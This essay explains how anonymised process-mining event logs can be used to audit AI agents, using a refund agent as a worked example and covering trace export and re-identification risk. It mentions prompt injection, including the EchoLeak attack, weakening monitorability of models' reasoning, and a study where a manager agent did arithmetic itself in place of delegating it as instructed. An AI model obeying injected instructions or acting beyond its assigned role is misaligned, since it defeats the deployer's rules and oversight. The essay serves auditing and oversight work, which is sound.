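# Anonymised event logs as a model for auditing the actions of AI agents

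## What event logs and agent traces record, and what an auditor needs

Process mining uses the records that organisations' computer systems keep to study how those organisations carry out their work. Research began in the late 1990s, and about two decades later van der Aalst, in *Process Mining*, counted over 40 commercial tools and thousands of organisations that used them. The records are analysed as an event log, a table in which each row records one step, such as the approval of an order or the discharge of a patient. Event logs describe people and firms in some detail, so since about 2019 researchers have developed ways to measure what a log reveals and to reduce what it reveals before an outsider sees it.

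Companies that deploy AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools one step after another, for instance to query a database or make a payment. Someone outside the team that runs the agent may need to check what it did, but the record of its actions contains customers' details and company rules. An anonymised event log is one possible substitute for that record.

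### The event log of a refund agent

A retailer might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. Amazon's cloud division has launched products of this kind, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The retailer's agent can take six kinds of step: read the request (R), look up the order (L), check the refund policy (C), ask a human for approval (A), pay the refund (P) and send the customer a message (M). Here are two requests from the same morning.

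| Case | Activity | Time | Amount (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | read request (R) | 10:02:05 | 7,500 |
| 7 | look up order (L) | 10:02:09 | 7,500 |
| 8 | read request (R) | 10:02:11 | 2,000 |
| 7 | check policy (C) | 10:02:14 | 7,500 |
| 8 | look up order (L) | 10:02:16 | 2,000 |
| 7 | ask a human for approval (A) | 10:02:18 | 7,500 |
| 8 | pay refund (P) | 10:02:21 | 2,000 |
| 8 | send message (M) | 10:02:24 | 2,000 |
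| 7 | pay refund (P) | 10:31:40 | 7,500 |
| 7 | send message (M) | 10:31:43 | 7,500 |

Each row is an event, and most process-mining tools need only three of its attributes: a case identifier, shared by all events in one run of the process (here, one refund request); an activity, which names the type of step; and a time, which puts the events of a case in order. Other columns, such as the amount, are optional, but they contain much of what an auditor wants to see and much of what a company would rather keep private.

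The order of events in a log may be unreliable. Van der Aalst points out that in a widely used log from a Dutch academic hospital, 85% of the events have the same timestamp as the event before, because many entries have only a date. If the refund log had only dates, nobody could tell from them whether a policy check came before or after a payment.

Group the rows by case, sort them by time and keep only the activities, and each case becomes a sequence. Case 7 is R L C A P M and case 8 is R L P M. (Process miners call this a "trace", a word that agent developers use for something much larger.) The full example has ten cases:

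| Cases | Sequence | Amounts (euros) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | R L C P M | 300; 1,200; 2,900; 4,800 | paid after a policy check |
| 5–7 | R L C A P M | 5,200; 6,100; 7,500 | paid after a policy check and human approval |
| 8 | R L P M | 2,000 | paid with no policy check |
| 9 | R L L L C A P M | 9,000 | paid after three look-ups, a policy check and human approval |
| 10 | R L C M | 700 | refused after a policy check |

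A variant is a distinct sequence together with the number of cases that follow it, so this log has five variants. *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023) defines an event log as a multiset of sequences, which is a collection where the same sequence can occur more than once. In that notation, the refund log is [⟨R,L,C,P,M⟩⁴, ⟨R,L,C,A,P,M⟩³, ⟨R,L,P,M⟩, ⟨R,L,L,L,C,A,P,M⟩, ⟨R,L,C,M⟩]. This version omits identifiers, times and amounts but keeps the order of steps.

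In real logs, a fifth of the variants often covers about four fifths of the cases, and the remaining cases, according to van der Aalst, often contain most of the compliance problems. The refund log has a similar pattern. Two variants cover seven cases, and the one case that breaks the retailer's rule is among the three that each follow a path of their own. The number of variants alone doesn't show how unevenly the cases are spread. Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, note that 20 variants in 100 cases could mean one variant with 81 cases and 19 with a single case each, or 20 variants with five cases each. An auditor looking for oddities would start with the 19 single cases, which are also the easiest to link to a particular customer.

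### The directly-follows graph

Most process-mining tools open a log by drawing its directly-follows graph. *Discovering Process Maps from Event Streams* (2018) describes it as a graph whose nodes are activities and whose arrows link an activity to the one that comes immediately after it, with a count on every node and arrow. Two extra nodes mark the start and end of a case. For the refund log the arrows have these counts, reading from the row to the column:

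| From \ to | R | L | C | A | P | M | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | | | | | | |
| R | | 10 | | | | | |
| L | | 2 | 9 | | 1 | | |
| C | | | | 4 | 4 | 1 | |
| A | | | | | 4 | | |
| P | | | | | | 9 | |
| M | | | | | | | 10 |

The step from L to P occurs once, in case 8. The step from L to L occurs twice, but both times in case 9, so a count of two does not mean two customers. Summing over cases therefore doesn't always hide the individual case. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2021) gives a hospital example in which an arrow with a count of 1 shows that a single patient left without a stay on the ward.

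The graph loses the link between steps of the same case. Its arrows allow the path R L L P M, which no case followed. Van der Aalst illustrates the problem with a pizza recipe in which the cook adds three toppings in any order. There are six possible orders, but the graph of this recipe has loops between the toppings, so it also allows a pizza with ten helpings of each.

For the same reason, the arrow from L to P is only a hint of a violation. If the agent had checked the policy, looked up the order again and then paid, the run would be R L C L P M, which has the same arrow but no violation. In the refund log the inference is safe because no arrow leads from C back to L, so a run that goes straight from L to P cannot have passed through C. It probably would not be safe in a log with a few hundred more cases.

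Agents produce sequences regular enough for such graphs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds them from twelve public collections of agent runs, including runs by retail service agents, and reports between 6 and 42 activities per collection. For the retail agents, a graph built from some of the runs accounted for practically every step in the rest. But the method drops any arrow that occurs exactly once, unless it is the only way onward from its activity. This is reasonable for predicting an agent's next step, but on the refund log it would delete the arrow from L to P, which shows the violation.

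### Discovery and conformance checking

Drawing the graph is a simple form of process discovery, which means producing a model of a process from its event log. More elaborate methods produce models that can show optional steps, or steps that may happen in any order. A discovered model describes what happened, which may not be what should have happened. For example, a model that fits all ten refund cases would have to make the policy check optional, because case 8 skipped it.

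To find fault, an auditor needs a standard from outside the log. Conformance checking compares the recorded sequences with a model or rule of how the process should run. *Auditing 2.0*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, mentions a rule that purchase orders above a million euros need two checks. It also reports an overall conformance of 99.5% for a Dutch municipality's log of 796 applications and 5,187 events. An auditor is more interested in the remaining 0.5%, and the software marks where in the process those deviations occur.

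The auditor of the refund agent has one rule to test: a policy check must precede every payment. This is a standard form of rule, known as precedence. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) gives it as a requirement that whenever activity b happens, activity a has happened before it. In the logical notation of *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) it is G(b → O a), where G means "at every point in the sequence" and O means "at least once up to now". Put P for b and C for a, and test each case:

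- Cases 1–7 and case 9 satisfy the rule, since a C stands somewhere before the P.
- Case 8 breaks it.
- Case 10 has no payment, so the condition never arises and the case counts as "vacuously" satisfied.

Case 10 complied but involved no payment, so nine of ten cases comply, compared with eight of nine payments. An agent that refused most requests could therefore have a high compliance rate per case even if many of the payments it made did not comply.

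Small changes in the rule's wording can also change which cases pass. Chain precedence, a stricter version, requires the check to come directly before the payment. Cases 5, 6, 7 and 9 would then also fail, only because a human approved them between the check and the payment. Plain precedence would pass a run that checked the policy once and then paid twice.

### What an agent trace contains and why an auditor wants it

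Each row of the refund log comes from a much fuller record called an agent trace, which covers one complete run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from government AI institutes, research organisations and universities, lists what such records can include: instructions and user messages, the model's responses and reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output, and metadata such as times and error codes. For one refund, the trace could contain the retailer's standing instructions to the agent, the customer's complaint word for word, the order record with name and address, the text of the refund policy, the model's notes on whether the claim qualifies, the payment details and the closing message.

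An auditor wants this record partly to find broken rules. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) centre an audit on three questions: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They focus on rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that an agent needs the user's approval before using a certain tool. Each check has three possible results: the run complied, it broke the rule, or the record has too little information to decide. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log holds.

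Protecting confidential information can remove evidence that an audit needs. If the retailer deleted all C events from the log because it considers its policy checks confidential, all nine payments would look like violations to an auditor who didn't know about the deletion. An auditor who did know couldn't judge any of them. Deleting the amounts would not affect checks of this rule.

Even the full ten-case log doesn't show whether the check in case 8 was skipped by the agent or ran without being logged because the logging failed. Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase as a possible remedy.

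An auditor who knows that case 8 broke the rule still needs to know why, and the sequence R L P M does not show this. The policy tool may have returned an error, or the customer's message may have contained an instruction to skip the check, which the agent obeyed. Security researchers call this second case prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses a real vulnerability of this kind, EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw but left out the material that would explain why the assistant complied. The paper argues that investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning. It also accepts that activity logs may hold personal information, and proposes redacted versions for routine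 incident reports and fuller logs for investigators.

The third use is counting how often an agent does something, such as paying without a check or retrying a look-up. Auditors traditionally tested samples, but van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues argued that event logs let them test every case. In the refund log, a random sample of three cases would miss case 8 seven times out of ten. They acknowledge that auditors who look at every case find more exceptions and have to follow them up.

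An auditor can easily count a behaviour only when the log records it under a name. Dubois and colleagues searched the text of runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find those in which a model had refused to continue. They found a few but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. Calls to a payment tool don't vary in this way, so an auditor can easily count payments using an activity column. That column doesn't show how often the agent misled a customer in its closing message.

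### The parties, and two kinds of secret

Five parties have a stake in the refund record. The deployer is the retailer, which runs the agent and holds its traces. The auditor is a person or body outside the team that runs the agent. Jans and Eulerich describe two kinds of auditor in financial auditing: an internal department that belongs to the company but is independent of its business units, and an external firm that gives an opinion on the accounts. How much a deployer will show may well depend on which kind of auditor is asking. The record also includes the customers who asked for refunds and the employees who approve them. The times in case 7 suggest that someone took 29 minutes to approve a refund. The software vendor supplies the agent or the model inside it, and may regard its prompts and tool designs as trade secrets.

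No single version of the record suits everyone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a full record may expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning, while a short summary may leave out evidence that someone needs to challenge a decision.

Elkoumy and colleagues separate the interests at risk into privacy and confidentiality. Privacy is the right of individuals to control how others collect, use and disclose their personal data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see protected information. When the main concern is the rights of a customer, a patient or a worker, they count it as a privacy issue, and otherwise as one of confidentiality. For the refund agent, the customer's address and the employee's 29 minutes are matters of privacy because they concern individuals, while the vendor's prompts are a matter of confidentiality because they concern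 a firm. A list of the retailer's best customers is both. In their review of the process-mining literature up to 2021, Elkoumy and colleagues found methods against threats to each, but none that dealt with both together.

The retailer has a secret of the second kind, an internal rule that sends every refund above 5,000 euros to a human. This rule is why cases 5, 6, 7 and 9 contain an A. Removing names doesn't protect the rule, because it identifies nobody. The retailer has good reason to guard it, since a customer who knew the threshold could split a doubtful claim for 6,000 euros into two claims for 3,000 and avoid human review. The auditor can test whether a policy check preceded each payment without knowing the threshold. To test whether the large refunds went to a human, the auditor would need to know the threshold or have someone else make the comparison.

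## Converting an agent trace into an event log

The refund agent's software records a trace of each run, and a separate program, the exporter, turns the traces into rows of the refund log. Whoever writes the exporter must decide what counts as a case, which steps become activities and how to order them. Each decision affects which violations an auditor can find.

### How software records an agent's run

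*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging package that sorts its records into three groups, called surfaces. The operational surface covers the agent's function calls, with their arguments, results and durations. The cognitive surface covers prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning it writes out. The contextual surface covers traffic with databases, websites and files. When the refund agent looks up an order, the call is operational, the model's note on why it needs the order is cognitive, and the query to the order database is contextual. Every record has a timestamp and identifiers that tie it to its run and step.

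One look-up leaves several records. The package also writes one record when a function starts and another when it finishes, so an exporter that turned each record into an event would show two payments for every refund. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the design but report no tests of it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, offers a common format for much the same material. Its basic record, the span, covers one operation and holds a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span covers the agent's whole run, with a "chat" span beneath it for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call.

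By default, these spans contain very little text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers of recording software not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, because such content is sensitive and often large. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that captured messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including users' personal data. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

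A retailer that keeps the default settings still gets the name and time of each tool call, plus an error class if the call failed. That is almost an event log, and it would be enough to catch case 8, in which the agent paid without a policy check. It would not include the amounts, which are in the arguments and results, and nobody can recover them later if the software didn't capture them.

The format is not final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names may change, so an exporter written for one version could miss fields in the next.

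*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a review of 90 studies of agent traces, divides a trace into structured metadata and largely unstructured content. The metadata includes span types, model names and the links between spans. The content includes user questions, retrieved documents and model messages. An event log consists mostly of the metadata.

They also found that a detailed log may not contain sufficient evidence. Many of the logging methods they compared record inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or permissions. A refund trace could run to thousands of lines without showing whether the agent was allowed to pay 7,500 euros on its own. If the original log lacks this information, auditors can only infer it.

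### Choosing the case and the activities

The session is the simplest choice of case because the recording software often assigns it an identifier. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats each session as a case for conversations with agents. The refund log uses the request instead, and the request's identifier may appear only in a tool's arguments or in the customer's message.

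An audit can miss violations if each case is too broad. If the retailer made each customer a case, a policy check in March would satisfy the rule that a check must precede every payment, even for a June payment whose request nobody checked. Cases that are too narrow can make the audit report violations that didn't happen. If the refund agent hands payments to a second agent whose software starts a new identifier, the second agent's cases would contain payments but no checks. Wang and colleagues found that logging methods capture the links between agents less consistently than the steps of a single agent, so this problem could be common.

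Tool calls are easy to convert, since the tool's name can serve as the activity. Model calls are harder because in OpenTelemetry's example they are all "chat" spans, and an agent usually calls the model between one tool and the next. If the exporter kept them, steps L and P of case 8 would become L, chat, P, and the directly-follows graph would lose the arrow from L to P, which was a possible sign of the violation. The retailer's exporter can leave the model calls out.

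An agent that mostly talks makes few tool calls from which to build an event log. For such agents, *Mining Workflow Graphs* uses a language model to read all the sessions, write a shared list of activity labels and assign one to each turn, so that three differently worded requests for confirmation become the same activity. Wang and colleagues caution that the same record can yield different labels depending on how the labelling is done. An auditor's counts of these labels therefore depend partly on the labelling model.

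A tool's name may also be too general to show what the agent did. *AgentSpy* (2026) compares runs by the files and programs that an agent touches, and includes an example where the agent ran a script to search Google Scholar. The agent's own record contained one command and the script's error message. If the refund agent made its payments through a script, its trace might likewise show the script but not the payments.

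*Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) points out that tools also change while an agent is in use. If the retailer renamed its policy tool and nobody updated the exporter, policy checks would appear to have stopped on the day of the change.

### Ordering the events

An agent can run several tool calls at once, so start times alone don't show whether one call finished before another began. Suppose the refund agent starts a policy check (C) at 10:02:14 and the payment (P) at 10:02:15, and the result of the check arrives at 10:02:17. Sorted by start time, the log has C before P and satisfies the rule, even though the agent started the payment before the result arrived. To catch this, the auditor needs to know when the check ended and when the payment began, so the exporter has to keep both times.

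If agents run on different machines, their clocks may disagree by more than the time between two steps. The link from a span to the span that triggered it is then better evidence of their order than the timestamps are.

Parallel steps can occur in either order, so the directly-follows graph has arrows in both directions between them, and a process-mining tool may classify them as independent. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) shows that this classification comes from the tool's own rule and that the table of counts cannot confirm it. A single arrow also doesn't show that one step used the other's result. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that adjacent tool calls may be unrelated, while a later call may use something produced many steps earlier.

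*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) compares many runs of the same task to infer which steps must precede which. In its tests on cloud-computing tasks, the Inductive Miner, a standard process-mining method, got a perfect score for producing workable orders, but only because its models were permissive. Such models are of little use to an auditor because they let violations through.

### One step before and after conversion

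The last step in the export is to choose which other fields to keep as attributes. Here is an invented record of the policy check in case 7, where a customer wants a refund for a damaged sofa, beside the event row it becomes.

| Part of the raw step | Content in the trace | Event row |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | session, tool call, parent span | case 7 |
| Tool | check_refund_policy | check policy (C) |
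| Start and end | 10:02:14.2 to 10:02:14.9 | 10:02:14 |
| Amount | not in this step | 7,500 |
| Arguments | sofa; damaged on arrival; 9 days since delivery | none |
| Result | damaged goods: refund within 30 days; above 5,000 euros: human approval | none |
| Model's notes | the seam was torn on arrival, so look up the rule for damaged goods | none |
| Error | none reported | none |

The amount comes from the order record, which the agent had fetched five seconds earlier. The exporter copied the amount to every row of the case.

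The row omits the facts the agent submitted, the rule it got back, the model's notes, the end time, the link to the parent span and the call's success status. Removing the rule protects the retailer, because it contained the confidential 5,000-euro threshold. The submitted facts describe a customer's purchase, and free text like the model's notes often contains personal data too. But an auditor would need these same fields to judge whether the agent applied the policy correctly.

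Converting a trace can make it much smaller. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) converts 3,973 runs of coding agents into graphs. The raw runs average about 3 million characters, and the graphs average 35 nodes and 50 arrows.

### Events that belong to several objects

Even a well-chosen case doesn't fit every event. Suppose a customer sends one message with two claims of 3,000 euros each, both for order 501, and the agent handles them in one session:

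| Activity | Objects involved |
|---|---|
| read request (R) | request 11, request 12 |
| look up order (L) | request 11, request 12, order 501 |
| check policy (C) | request 11, order 501 |
| pay refund (P) | request 11, order 501 |
| pay refund (P) | request 12, order 501 |
| send message (M) | request 11, request 12 |

With the session as the case, the sequence is R L C P P M. Both payments come after a check, so the rule appears to hold. With the request as the case, request 12 has the sequence R L P M, which violates the rule because no check precedes the payment. But this version copies the shared events into both cases, so six events become nine rows and the log shows two look-ups where the agent made one. The standard names for these distortions, given in *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026), are convergence, when events are duplicated,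 and divergence, when unrelated behaviour is interleaved in one case.

Neither version shows that the payments for a single order add up to 6,000 euros, which is above the limit for human approval. The auditor has to group the events by order to see that.

With an object-centric log, the auditor doesn't have to choose between grouping events by request and grouping them by order. *EHHN* (2026) defines each event in such a log as having one activity, one time and one or more objects, each with a type such as "request" or "order". An object's sequence is all the events it takes part in, sorted by time, with an index number to break ties. The auditor can then read the same log by request to find the missing check and by order to find the split claim. OCEL 2.0 is a file format for such logs.

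A log format that lets one event be linked to several objects suits agents because one step often concerns several things at once. A refund agent's policy check could be linked to the request, the session, the agent that made the call and the version of the policy it consulted. An auditor could then find every payment that relied on an outdated version.

Object-centric logs take more work to build. *ExOAR* (2025) notes that extracting objects and activities from text such as support tickets is much more demanding than extracting an ordinary event log. Order numbers, for example, tend to appear in the middle of a customer's complaint. The extra links also give an outsider more ways to identify a customer.

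### What process discovery has found in agents' runs

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) tested how much an agent's behaviour varies when the input stays the same. They ran a small calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The application had three agents: one to break expressions into steps, one to do the arithmetic with tools, and a manager to delegate the work. Each run was a case, and each activity combined the names of an agent and the tool it called. The researchers then drew one graph showing how often steps followed each other and another showing which steps seemed to depend on others.

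The graphs showed that the calculator agent sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. The logs showed that the model had added them. The graphs also showed that in most runs the manager did arithmetic itself, although its instructions were only to delegate.

The second finding depended on how the researchers had defined an activity. If they had used only tool names, the log would have shown additions and divisions but not which agent performed them. An exporter that removed agents' names to protect a company's system design would have hidden the breach.

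Giving the manager an empty list of tools did not fully solve the problem. The manager stopped calling tools only after the researchers also tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's description.

Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs such a test needs. If a share p of all runs takes a certain path, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a path that one run in a hundred takes, this chance falls below 5% only after 298 runs, slightly more than the 290 they had. So a retailer that tested its agent 290 times and saw no skipped check could not quite rule out, with 95% confidence, that the agent skips a check in one run in a hundred. The calculator was a toy with a single input, and the researchers call for tests on real applications.

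*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) comes closer to an audit. It applies conformance checking to 371 cases from an example coffee shop where several agents take and prepare orders. The check showed that the order agent left out the step that calculates the total, and that the barista agent skipped estimating the preparation time and later remade an item.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses process mining to improve agents. It uses OpenTelemetry traces to build a "workflow view", a graph in which each node groups the model calls that share the same standing instructions. This turns model calls into activities without anyone having to label the calls' text.

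However, the graph only shows where in the workflow to look. To find out what goes wrong there, the method compares the text that successful and failed runs produced at a node, then adds corrections to the instructions. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, this raised the agent's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. An event log without text would support only the first stage of this method, finding where to look.

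### What activity names and order can settle

An auditor with a reliable log of activities can establish whether the agent skipped a check, whether a human approved a payment beforehand and how often the agent repeated a look-up. The auditor often can't learn any of this from the final output. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs that produced the same answer and can be told apart only by their sequence of actions. The agent searched for and read files first in one run, and retrieved nothing in the other.

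Activity C records that the agent called the policy tool, even if the call timed out. Adding the error class as another attribute lets an auditor separate completed checks from failed ones. OpenTelemetry's conventions require traces to include the error class when an operation fails.

The event log doesn't show whether the agent did the check properly. In case 7, the agent told the policy tool that the sofa had arrived 9 days earlier. Suppose the order record shows 39 days, which is past the 30-day limit. The event row would be the same, and the case would still pass every test of event order, including the one for human approval. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the argument the agent gave the tool with the order record, and the event log contains neither.

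Comparing runs with each other wouldn't reveal a mistake that the agent made every time. An agent that always miscounted the days, for example, would produce a log with no unusual variants. David and colleagues note that their own comparison of good and bad runs misses defects that all runs share.

The model's notes might show that it misread the date, but they are incomplete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with at most six minutes for earlier models. So if the notes in case 7 never mention the delivery date, the auditor can't conclude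 that the model ignored it.

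## How the order and timing of events identify people and firms

The refund log contains no names, addresses or messages. But a reader who already knows something about a customer may still recognise that customer's case, and can then read everything else the log records about it.

### Attacks on a log without names

Elkoumy and colleagues consider an attacker who has legitimate access to a log and breaks no rules, but tries to learn more from it than its publisher intended. An auditor could be this kind of attacker, and so could anyone who later receives the auditor's copy. Here are five of the attacks Elkoumy and colleagues describe, applied to the refund log.

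| Attack | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage | match outside knowledge to a single case | A colleague knows that the retailer refused a customer's claim that morning. Only case 10 has no payment, so the claim was for 700 euros. |
| Intersection | compare two logs that cover the same person | The retailer and its delivery firm both publish logs with rounded amounts. Four refunds exceed 5,000 euros, but only one of them fits a sofa collection in the delivery firm's log. |
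| Difference | subtract one total from another | All refunds paid add up to 39,000 euros. Without cases that had repeated look-ups the total is 30,000, so the one customer with repeated look-ups received 9,000. |
| Membership | find out whether a person is in the log at all | A customer complained that the agent kept looking up the same order. The graph has an arrow from L to L, so this customer's request is probably in the log. |
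| Frequency analysis | decode pseudonyms from where and how often they occur | The exporter replaces activity names with codes. The code that begins all ten cases must stand for "read request". |

If the retailer exported only the refund requests it suspected of fraud, a person's presence in the log reveals that their request was under suspicion. Their presence matters little if the log covers all refunds.

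Frequency analysis can expose employees too. In a hospital example from Elkoumy and colleagues, an attacker who knows that only one person registered patients on a certain day can decode that person's pseudonym. If the retailer had a single supervisor on duty that morning, the same method would reveal who took 29 minutes to approve the refund in case 7.

A difference attack can also use two versions of the same diagram. *Differentially Private Inductive Miner* (2024) describes an attacker who compares a hospital's process model before and after a patient's visit and works out the patient's sequence from the change. In the refund log, only case 8 produces the arrow from L to P. Someone who saw the diagram shortly before and after that customer's request could infer that the agent had paid without a policy check.

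Auditors who receive a new export every month hold a series of anonymised versions of the same log. *Privacy-Preserving Continuous Event Data Publishing* (2021) defines attacks that compare two such releases, using some of a person's activities and roughly when that person's case began. A retailer would therefore have to assess each export together with the ones it has already sent.

### Measuring uniqueness

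Linkage works when the attacker's knowledge fits exactly one case. Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, turn this into a number:

uniqueness = (number of cases whose m known points occur together in no other case) ÷ (number of all cases)

A point is one event together with what the attacker knows about it, such as its activity, time or amount, and m is the number of points the attacker knows.

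If an attacker knows the complete sequence of events in a refund case, uniqueness is 3/10. Cases 8, 9 and 10 each have a unique sequence, while each of the other seven shares its sequence with at least two other cases. If the attacker knows the amount, uniqueness is 10/10 even without the sequence, because no two requests were for the same sum. The customer's bank knows the amount of every refund that the retailer paid.

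The figure of 3/10 assumes that the attacker knows the complete list of steps in a case. An attacker who knows only that the agent read a request, looked up an order, paid and sent a message cannot single out case 8, because cases 1–7 and 9 also contain those four steps. Case 8 is unique because it lacks the check, and outsiders rarely learn that a step didn't happen. They are also unlikely to learn that case 10 has no payment, unless the customer mentions the refusal. Only case 9 can be singled out by the steps that did happen, because it has three look-ups.

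*Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge an attacker may have: which activities occurred, how often each occurred, and in what order. In the refund log, all ten cases include a look-up, but only case 9 has three, so an attacker who knows that a case had three look-ups can identify it. Knowing the order as well adds nothing here, since all the cases go through the steps in the same order. It would help if the agent sometimes paid first and checked the policy afterwards.

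### Uniqueness in twelve public logs

Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues applied their measure to the 12 public event logs in a Dutch research repository in which each case belonged to a person, including logs of hospital bills and road traffic fines. For each case, they drew m points at random and counted how many cases contained the same points. They repeated this with different columns visible. In 11 of the 12 logs, uniqueness exceeded 62%. The remaining log had no unique cases, which they attributed to its small number of activities and to timestamps that gave only the date.

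One of the logs covers 1,049 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at a Dutch hospital. It shows how much depends on what the attacker knows:

| What the attacker knows | Share of cases that are unique |
|---|---|
| four events with exact times | 100% |
| four events with dates only | 31% |
| all events with dates only | 70% |
| all activities, departments and the age group, but no times | about 37% |
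| activities and the age group | at most 9% |

Exact times create most of the risk of identification. In the refund log, no two events happened in the same second, so anyone who knows that a payment went out at 10:31:40 can tell that it belongs to case 7. If the log contained only dates, the dates would not distinguish anyone, because all ten requests came in on one morning.

The 100% figure measures what the sepsis log would have revealed with accurate times. Before releasing the log, its publishers shifted the start of each case by a random amount and moved the later events by the same amount, so an attacker who knew a patient's true times would not find them in the log.

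Attributes that stay the same throughout a case can be just as revealing. The log of the BPI Challenge 2018, a process-mining competition, holds 43,809 applications for European Union farm payments. The publishers had already grouped the payment amounts into 100 bands, but the band alone made 40.9% of cases unique. Adding the number of land parcels raised this to 69.8%, and using all the case attributes raised it to 84.5%.

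Those percentages measure uniqueness within the published sample. A farmer who is unique in the sample may share the same attributes with several farmers outside it, so Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate uniqueness in the whole population. For the payment band alone, the estimate fell to 16.1%. For all the attributes together it was about 97%, which is higher than in the sample. That can't be right, because their definition counts only cases that are unique in both the sample and the population, so the estimates are probably rough.

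A person's history of events can identify them even when their fixed attributes don't. In another of the logs, only 1.1% of cases were unique based on case attributes, but 84.4% were unique based on activities and the attributes of individual events.

Drawing the points at random avoided having to guess what an attacker knows. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues point out that it probably understates the risk, because a real attacker could look for unusual events. For example, a neighbour is more likely to hear about a return to hospital than about a routine blood test.

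Other assumptions tend to make the measure overstate the risk. It assumes that the attacker knows the points exactly and knows that the person is in the log, but the study did not test whether anyone has such knowledge. The researchers also did not try to name anyone. They deliberately avoided matching the logs against other data, and in most of their tables they hid which result belonged to which log. A unique case identifies a person only to someone who has another record with the same points and a name attached. The bank has such a record for case 7, but a stranger who finds the log online probably doesn't.

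### Why agents' sequences may be more distinctive

If an exporter deletes times and attributes and keeps only the order of activities, few cases remain unique in most of the 12 logs. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to the many different activities in those logs and the varying lengths of their cases.

With k activities, there are kⁿ possible sequences of n steps. Six activities allow 7,776 sequences of five steps, and 46 activities allow about 4 × 10¹⁶ sequences of ten steps. If sequences also vary in length, a single repeated step can make two cases differ.

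Agents often use many different tools, and the number of calls they make can vary widely from task to task. In one collection of retail and telecom tasks reported in *TRACER* (2026), agents use 46 different tools and make about 10 calls per task, with a standard deviation of nearly 6. In another, they use 81 tools and make 40 calls per task, with a standard deviation of 20. A corpus for training agents, described in *Davinci-Tool* (2026), contains calls to 2,260 differently named tools, but it pools many environments, and no single company's agent would use them all.

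So agent runs probably contain more unique sequences than traffic fines do, for example. But the number of possible sequences exaggerates the difference, because agents use some tools far more than others. In the collection with 40 calls per task, two tools account for half of all calls.

Agents also often repeat the same sequence of tool calls when given the same task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. Ten runs of the same task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences on average, depending on the model. The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the order of the calls. If a thousand customers ask a refund agent for much the same thing, many of them will probably share a sequence. But the tasks in the study were short, with even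 the hard ones averaging about three calls, and longer runs have more points at which they can diverge.

Agents' sequences also differ from patients' in who knows the steps, which may lower the risk of identification. A patient experiences each blood test and may tell other people about it. A customer sees the agent's messages and the payment but usually not the tool calls in between. Some of the variation between sequences has nothing to do with the customer. In tests by Fournier and colleagues, an agent system took different paths when given the same sum to calculate. If a sequence is unique because the model happened to look up an order twice, that helps only an attacker who knows about the second look-up. The people most likely to know are those who run the tools, since a payment provider or delivery service keeps its own record of the calls it receives.

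Nobody seems to have calculated uniqueness for a log of agent runs, so the net effect of these considerations is unclear. I expect it to differ between a refund agent with six activities and a general assistant with a hundred.

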